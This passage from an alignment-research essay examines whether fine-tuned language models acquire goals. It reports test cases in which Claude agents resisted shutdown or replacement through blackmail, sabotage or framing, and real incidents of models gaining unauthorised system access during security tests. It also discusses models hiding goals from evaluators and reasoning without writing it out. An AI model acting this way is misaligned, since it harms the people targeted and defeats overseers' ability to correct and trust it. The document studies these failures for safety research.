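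That conclusion goes further than the measure allows. Error-incoherence is the share of a model's error that comes from variance, so it can rise while the model becomes more reliable. If bias² falls from 5 to 0.5 and variance falls from 5 to 1.5, variance's share rises from 50% to 75%, although total error falls from 10 to 2. The measure also requires a known right answer, and it measures a model's answers rather than its goals. A chess player who always wants to win can blunder differently in every game, and a burglar can use the door one night and the window the next in pursuit of the same goal. The results are evidence that these models often fail at random on difficult questions, but only weak evidence about whether they have stable goals.

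### Training on cases and training on reasons

Good behaviour often does not spread as readily as emergent misalignment does. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), writing for a team at Anthropic, says that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, describe an example from the same company. In tests of older Claude models, an AI agent could protect itself or its assigned goal by blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Nearly all of Claude's safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chats, and it did not reliably carry over to situations in which Claude could act for itself. The researchers tried several kinds of additional training on Claude Sonnet 4:

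| Additional training | Amount of text | Misconduct in the three tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also discusses its values | About 30 million tokens | 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

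The advice differed greatly from the tests because the user faced the dilemma and Claude only had to discuss it. Training on it still worked as well as training on 28 times as much text about situations like those in the tests. In a separate automated audit of many kinds of misconduct, the model trained on advice did best overall, while training on dilemmas similar to the tests had not reduced misconduct. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5.

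Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching a model why an action is right can work better than showing it the action. Their results support this, but the training sets differed in more than the reasons they gave. Models trained on dilemmas similar to those in the tests, with good reasons, did very well in the tests, but training on advice transferred better, so using training situations unlike the test also seems to help. The quality of the reasons still mattered. Claude had rewritten each piece of advice to fit its constitution, Anthropic's account of how Claude should behave and why. When the researchers skipped this step, the misconduct rate was 19%.

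In another experiment, training models on documents about the constitution, along with stories about AI systems behaving well, reduced blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits of such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. But after this training the models gave different answers about what "Claude" thinks and what "you" think, so they had not fully adopted the character the documents described.

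Training on bad advice about cars may have changed models much more than training on thousands of examples of good behaviour did because few kinds of people would deliberately give harmful advice, while many kinds would refuse to blackmail someone, including those who only fear getting caught. Under the persona selection model, the bad advice would therefore reveal much more about the character. Giving reasons for good behaviour helps because it rules out some of the other explanations for that behaviour.

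### How to tell a goal from a widespread trait

A trait that affects many subjects may not be a goal. It could come from a persona, such as a villain's. It could be a style, such as sarcasm, which changes how the model writes but not what it tries to bring about. Or many behaviours could depend on one shared representation. If the same internal feature represents bad code, bad advice and bad people, strengthening it could make the model worse in all three areas without giving it a goal. Wang and colleagues cite work in which a minimal adjustment to a single weight matrix produced emergent misalignment, which fits this last explanation well.

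The best evidence that a model has a goal would be that it finds new ways to reach the same outcome when circumstances change. Suppose fine-tuning has made a model hostile, and researchers suspect it wants to avoid being replaced. They could put it in a simulated office where another program is about to take over its work, and vary which actions would prevent its replacement.

| Explanation | A polite request would prevent it | The first attempt fails | A cruel act is possible but would not help |
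|---|---|---|---|
| Goal of avoiding replacement | Makes the request | Tries something else | Has no reason to do it |
| Persona of a villain | May threaten someone anyway | Does what a villain might do | May do it anyway |
| Hostile style | Asks rudely, if at all | Makes no special effort | Writes unkindly but does nothing |
| Shared representation | Probably behaves badly in some way | Makes no special effort | May do it if the situation activates the feature |

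The polite request is especially useful because a model with the goal would then behave better than one only playing a villain. Since a villain character can have goals too, researchers would need more than one trial. They would need to see the model pursue the same outcome in different jobs and under different names, and give up other things for it.

Most of the experiments on emergent misalignment do not test this, because the model only answers questions in them. The blackmail tests come closer. In one transcript, Claude reasoned that it had to prevent its shutdown because it could not serve American interests if it were shut down. Claude was reasoning from an end to a means, but the end came from the test's instructions. Claude also misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a different name, which suggests that the persona mattered.

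Real incidents raise the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) discusses cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The company attributed them partly to motivated reasoning and to a willingness to do harm "in pursuit of a narrow task". The models pursued their tasks flexibly, but people had assigned those tasks. To show that a model has a lasting goal of its own, researchers would have to find it pursuing an outcome nobody had asked for across many tasks.

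A capable model might also recognise the test and hide its goal, and its written reasoning may not reveal this. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Researchers may therefore need to find where a model represents the outcome it seems to pursue, and replace that representation with one of a different outcome. If the original outcome was really its goal, the model should now plan for the new one, even when that requires plans it has never made before.
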